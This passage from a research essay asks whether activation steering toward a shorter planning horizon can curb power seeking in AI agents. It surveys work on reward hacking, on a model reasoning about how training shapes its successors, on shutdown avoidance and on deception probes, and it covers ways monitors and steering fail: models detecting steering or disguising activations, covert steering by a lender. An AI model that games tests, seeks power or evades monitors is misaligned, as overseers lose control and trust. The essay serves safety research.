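A shorter horizon also weakens deterrence. Carlsmith's 2022 report describes how people might control an AI system by making it expect to be caught and to lose something it values. An annual audit does little to deter an agent that values only today's results. Its owner would need to detect misconduct and respond within the agent's horizon, which could mean checking its work every few minutes.

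The harms of neglecting the future may still be easier to manage than a hidden bid for power. An agent that neglects the future doesn't necessarily hide it, so people can look for the neglect and set rules against it. A short horizon therefore seems most useful for short, reversible tasks under close supervision, and least useful for agents that run important systems for months.

### A model that reasons about future models

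At least one current model seems to sometimes consider consequences well beyond its task. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being asked, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same kind of reasoning could preserve bad goals.

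A change to future models comes after the current episode has ended, so a model guided by reasoning about such changes isn't myopic in the sense the argument requires, however it answers questions about money. The model's history also fits Carlsmith's concern about training for long tasks. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* describes GLM-5.2 as its maker's flagship for long-horizon work and says GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, added a major round of training for agents. But evidence from one model can't show that this training caused the reasoning.

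The observation is also far from power seeking. The model reasoned this way only occasionally, apparently to preserve what the developers wanted. A model can write about its effect on later models because it has read discussions of the subject, without acting any differently. The essay *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests investigating such cases by writing the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model complete the reasoning and the answer. If GLM-5.3 acted differently when its reasoning began with a thought about future models, that would be evidence that such thoughts can affect what it does. The method wouldn't work well for reasoning that the model never writes down.

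GLM-5.3 belongs to a line of models with about 744 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the horizon studies. It is therefore unclear whether the steered models reason about their successors, or whether making them less patient about money would affect such reasoning.

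## Using a horizon vector to enforce myopia in an agent

An operator would try to make an agent myopic by subtracting a horizon vector from the residual stream throughout the agent's run. This would restrain the agent only if it changed what the agent pursues as well as what it advises, kept working over thousands of steps and tool calls, and was strong enough that gaining power was no longer worth the effort. The agent would also still have to be able to do its job. No published experiment seems to have used a horizon vector on an agent or measured its effect on power seeking, so the evidence comes from tests on single questions and from vectors for other traits.

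### Aims as well as advice

Mráz and Shenk's money questions test only the advice a model gives. In Cook and colleagues' job search, where the model pursues its own income, patience vectors had no consistent effect. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, list control of an agent's goals among the possible uses of activation methods. They suggest that these methods might change goals more directly than a prompt can, but they do not present this as a result.

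Vectors for traits other than planning horizon can also change what an agent does. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested steering on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in 50 scenarios of up to five turns. The model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, it asked the user for help 1.04 times per scenario and used its other tools 0.30 times. With an autonomy vector added, it asked 0.12 times and used the other tools 2.10 times.

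A vector for persistence, which is closer to a long horizon, never significantly shifted the model towards acting on its own. At higher strengths, this vector and one for risk-taking only made the model do less. Yap concludes that all five vectors tested mainly changed whether the model acts or defers to the user. The vectors came from probe weights, and vectors computed from a difference of means might have worked better. A horizon vector could still have the same fault. An agent that did less of everything would also seek less power, so the steering would appear to work in a test that measured only power seeking.

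### Thousands of steps

The best evidence about long runs concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests, which a program could pass only by cheating. They built their vectors from runs of roughly 80,000 tokens and up to 120 turns each. The unsteered model cheated on 27 per cent of the corrupted tasks. They then added a vector, optimised to prevent cheating, at every token of the model's reasoning. With this vector, the model never cheated, and the share of uncorrupted tasks it solved rose from 75 to 82 per cent.

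So a vector can stay effective through tool calls and long reasoning, at least against a behaviour that is easy to recognise in examples. A prompt listing principles against reward hacking did almost as well, lowering the rate to 2 per cent. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to weaken as the context grows and software compresses it, which would favour steering over prompting in very long runs.

A rare failure is also more likely to occur in a run of thousands of steps. If a vector fails on one decision in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 decisions is 63 per cent. If the agent can gain power in a single step, one failure is enough to defeat the purpose of the vector.

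Short-term steering may not reliably stop an agent from following a slow plan, because the agent's repeated choices to wait would not be independent. Under the strongest short-term steering at layer 40, Qwen3-32B still recommended the later reward 36.3 per cent of the time. If an agent made ten such choices independently, it would wait all ten times only about once in 25,000 attempts. But an agent that judges a prize worth waiting for on Monday will probably think the same on Tuesday, especially if it has written the plan in its notes.

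It is also unclear which tokens to steer. Yap found that the autonomy vector had no effect when added only during text generation, and concluded that whether the model would act or ask was determined while it processed the prompt. Meek and colleagues successfully steered another Qwen3.5 model using only generated tokens. The results may differ because the behaviours differ, since the decision to cheat can occur halfway through a model's reasoning.

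Brief steering might do less damage over a long agent run. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the first few tokens kept most of the effect on harmful requests in OLMo 3 7B and preserved more of the model's general ability than steering the whole answer. In one example, steering the last token of the prompt made the model write "Sorry", and it then continued the refusal without further steering. An agent makes a new decision after every tool result, so an operator would probably have to repeat the steering at each turn.

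The model might also resist the steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* notes that models can weakly detect when someone is steering them, and that developers can fairly easily train them to do so. An agent on a long run has more of its own oddly short-sighted text to notice.

### Steering on measures of power

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested steering on a measure of power in *Representation Engineering*, though not with a horizon vector. They used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that scores how much power a player gains and how immorally the player acts. They trained small sets of extra weights to change the model's internal representations, instead of adding a vector at run time. The table gives averages over 30 games.

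| Llama 2 chat model | Steering | Game reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Away from power and immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | Towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | Away from power and immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |
| 13 billion parameters | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
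| 13 billion parameters | Towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |

The agent's power score fell by 5 or 6 per cent with no clear loss of reward. That is encouraging for a method from 2023, but the reduction is small and far from a cap on power. Steering the larger model towards power had almost no effect, and the averages are reported without a margin of error. Since the intervention also targeted immorality, the lower power score may partly reflect the agent behaving more politely.

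Prompts can also change an agent's power score. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), four language-model agents with different prompts scored between 96.8 and 101.0, with the plain agent highest. That study's main method adjusts the agent's choice of action at run time without changing its activations.

More recent work directly targets the behaviours that worry safety researchers. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, steered a very small model's responses to shutdown. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) examines tendencies that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown. If an operator can steer against power seeking directly, steering the planning horizon instead adds an uncertain step. But a shorter horizon might also discourage ways of gaining power that nobody thought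 to include in the examples used for direct steering.

### Why a shift in preference is not a limit

Experiments have shown only that steering changes how strongly a model prefers earlier rewards. As the threshold calculation above showed, a large enough delayed gain can still outweigh steep discounting, and only a true cutoff, which gives no weight to rewards beyond the horizon, rules this out.

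With random sampling, the strongest short-term steering in Qwen3-32B raised the average indifference multiplier to 15.2 at layer 32, so on average the model would still wait for an offer more than about 15 times as large. At layer 40, it never recommended waiting ten years, even for 100 times the money. The model could be ignoring rewards beyond some cutoff or just discounting them steeply. Mráz and Shenk offered nothing larger, so their results can't distinguish the two.

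The time scale is a bigger problem. Under the hyperbolic formula, a k of about 0.085 per day reproduces the average multiplier of 8.3 that they measured at layer 40. At that k, a payment must be about 3.6 times as large for the model to wait a month, but only 9 per cent larger for it to wait a day and less than half a per cent larger for an hour. This conversion is rough, though it fits their finding that most of the change came at long delays. An agent can copy a password in a minute, and the vector may hardly affect choices over such short delays.

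Meek and colleagues also tested a cap, which might seem closer to a cutoff. It changes an activation only if its position along the vector exceeds a threshold τ:

h ← h − max(0, ⟨h, v⟩ − τ) v

In their tests, caps held cheating to 3 per cent or less without a significant loss of ability. If position along the horizon direction rises with the logarithm of time, a cap could leave a one-week horizon unchanged and shorten every horizon longer than a month to one month. Subtracting the vector would instead shorten all horizons by the same factor.

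But a cap would act on how the model represents time, which is different from how it values outcomes. The graded positions Gupta and Shenk measured followed the date of an awaited event. If the same direction also encodes the delay of a reward, a cap could make the model more willing to wait, because money due in ten years would seem a month away. Subtraction did not have this perverse effect on the money questions, but nobody has tried a cap on them.

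Finally, the agent has to stay useful. Programming never requires cheating, so Meek and colleagues could suppress it without removing anything the task required. But almost every job requires some patience, and short-term steering had already lowered Qwen3-32B's score on travel planning. The vector also doesn't separate waiting for a delivery from waiting for a chance to seize the bank account.

### Shortening the horizon during training

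Developers could instead train the agent on short episodes. Nothing that happens after an episode ends can affect its reward, so training doesn't encourage plans whose benefits come later. But myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a myopic agent.

MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, shortens the horizon within an episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including those many steps later. MONA credits the action only with

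r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's actual results. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

One test of MONA, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box and be rewarded again. Ordinary training passes credit for the second reward back to the earlier move that blocked the camera. Under MONA, that move gets no credit, because it brings no immediate reward and the overseer has no reason to approve of it.

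Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases with ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it cheated in 0.0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. The approval was close to ideal, since it came from a policy that already did the task properly. When Heath used approval from a trained classifier, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

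A variant of MONA counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with discounting, which reduces the influence of later rewards without eliminating it. A horizon vector has no such cutoff, although MONA's limits only what training rewards, not the trained agent's aims. On the grid, lengthening the cutoff tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely.

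MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and it fails if approval depends on results. In a loan-review task, the researchers based approval on the outcome after a frozen model finished the job. The agent learned to use the tone of its summary to convey an applicant's nationality, which the rules required it to leave out. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn even a brilliant strategy if its overseer can't recognise it as good. In 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

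### Limits outside the model, and what steering adds

An operator can also restrict the run by wiping the agent's memory after each job, stopping it after 50 tool calls, capping its spending and making its passwords expire. People can check that these limits hold without knowing the agent's aims. The limits also restrain a patient agent, though imperfectly, because it could leave instructions for a later run in a file or pay for a service that continues after the agent stops.

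Steering has practical advantages over retraining. Mráz and Shenk's main sweep of layers and strengths on the money questions took about 24 hours of computing. An operator with access to a model's weights could adjust the vector between jobs or turn it off for a job that requires patience. Yang and colleagues found that prompts gave a better balance of effect and side effects, but they still consider steering useful because increasing its strength can produce very strong effects.

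A horizon vector doesn't set a known bound on how far ahead the agent plans, or provide a way to confirm that the agent's horizon has changed in the decisions that matter. On present evidence, an operator could reasonably use one alongside limits on memory, tools and money, but could not reasonably relax those limits because of it.

### Reading the direction as a warning sign

A less ambitious use is to read the activations without changing them. Suppose the shop agent writes that it is only clearing this week's stock, but its activations resemble those usually seen with ten-year plans. *What is temporal awareness?* treats this gap between the stated and internal horizons as the signal to monitor. It cites probes that detected deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with scores of up to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues propose a fail-safe that would monitor a model's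 representation of time while the model runs and intervene if that representation drifts.

A long internal horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has a long-term plan. Models can encode a horizon without using it, as the investment prompts showed, and the agent might only be reading a thirty-year lease. The probe could also miss a real plan that depends on components it doesn't measure.

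False alarms would be common even with a good probe. Suppose one step in 10,000 involves a hidden long-term plan, and the probe catches 99 per cent of these steps but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would then be real. An alarm could still be a reason to look more closely at a run, but it wouldn't be enough to conclude that the agent is scheming.

Steering and monitoring along the same direction would also interfere with each other. If v has length one, then

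⟨h − αv, v⟩ = ⟨h, v⟩ − α

so subtracting the vector lowers the reading at that layer by exactly α, whatever the agent is planning. An operator who used both would have to take the reading before the subtraction, and even then it would reflect earlier tokens that the steering had already altered. Meek and colleagues add a warning about training a model against its monitor, since capable models can learn to disguise their activations.

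### Pressure for long horizons, and misuse

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and this ability is much of what customers pay for. A company that shortened its agents' horizons would give up some of this ability while its competitors kept it. Steering is easy to reverse, so the company could also turn the vector down whenever it slowed the agents' work.

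Mráz and Shenk warn that a malicious actor could use the same technique to steer a model towards decisions that conflict with users' values, and they call for access controls and monitoring. A lender, for example, could steer its financial assistant towards the short term, so that it recommended cash today over a much larger pension later. No instruction in the conversation would reveal the steering, and each answer could sound reasonable. An auditor could look for it by presenting the same offers of money to the assistant and to an unmodified copy of the model, but only if the lender disclosed which model it used.

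An attacker who took over the steering software could also reverse the sign of a vector meant to restrain an agent. Anyone relying on steering for safety would therefore have to protect the vector and its settings as carefully as the model's weights.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test needs an agent that already seeks power. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of Qwen3-32B to maximise its total points over a simulated year of running a shop, with 1,000 steps in the year and written reasoning switched on. They could then confirm that the copy invests in power and compute a new horizon vector for it.

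At intervals, the agent could give up its points for 2, 10 or 50 steps in return for control of the owner's account, which would multiply its later points by 3, 100 or 10,000 and prevent the owner from replacing it. The rules would guarantee the payoff, so that doubt about the payoff couldn't be mistaken for impatience. The agent would also be offered harmless investments, such as refitting the storeroom, that required giving up the same points for the same payoff, and some chances to gain power without giving up any points.

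The researchers would compare:

- no intervention
- an instruction to count only the points from the next few steps
- the horizon vector, subtracted at several strengths, with and without that instruction
- eight random vectors of the same length
- a vector for urgency and a vector for passivity
- an agent trained with a true cutoff of ten steps, to show what the results should look like

The researchers would mainly measure how often the agent makes each kind of investment, for every combination of cost and payoff. They would also record how often it succeeds on jobs of fewer than ten steps, how many tool calls it makes, and whether the results in the last 100 steps match those in the first 100. Two outside tests could show whether any effect carries over to other settings: *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures how readily agents pursue instrumental behaviours, and *ShutdownMod*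 (2026), which turns an agent's run into a test of how it responds to shutdown. The researchers should choose the layer and strength on separate runs, then do at least 300 runs in each condition. If no failure occurs in 300 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent per run.

The proposal would pass if, at one fixed steering strength, the agent refused every investment in power that took 10 or 50 steps, however large the payoff, even late in the run. It should still make harmless two-step investments and keep at least 90 per cent of its normal success on short jobs. The random, urgency and passivity vectors should not produce the same pattern.

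If the agent refused to triple its points but accepted a 10,000-fold gain, the vector would have made it less patient without making it myopic. If harmless two-step investments and tool calls fell by a similar amount, that would suggest the agent had become passive. If the instruction alone worked as well on the fine-tuned agent, there would be little reason to use the vector. The researchers should separately report cases where the agent can gain power without giving anything up, because even a perfectly myopic agent might take that power, and the owner would have to prevent this by other means.
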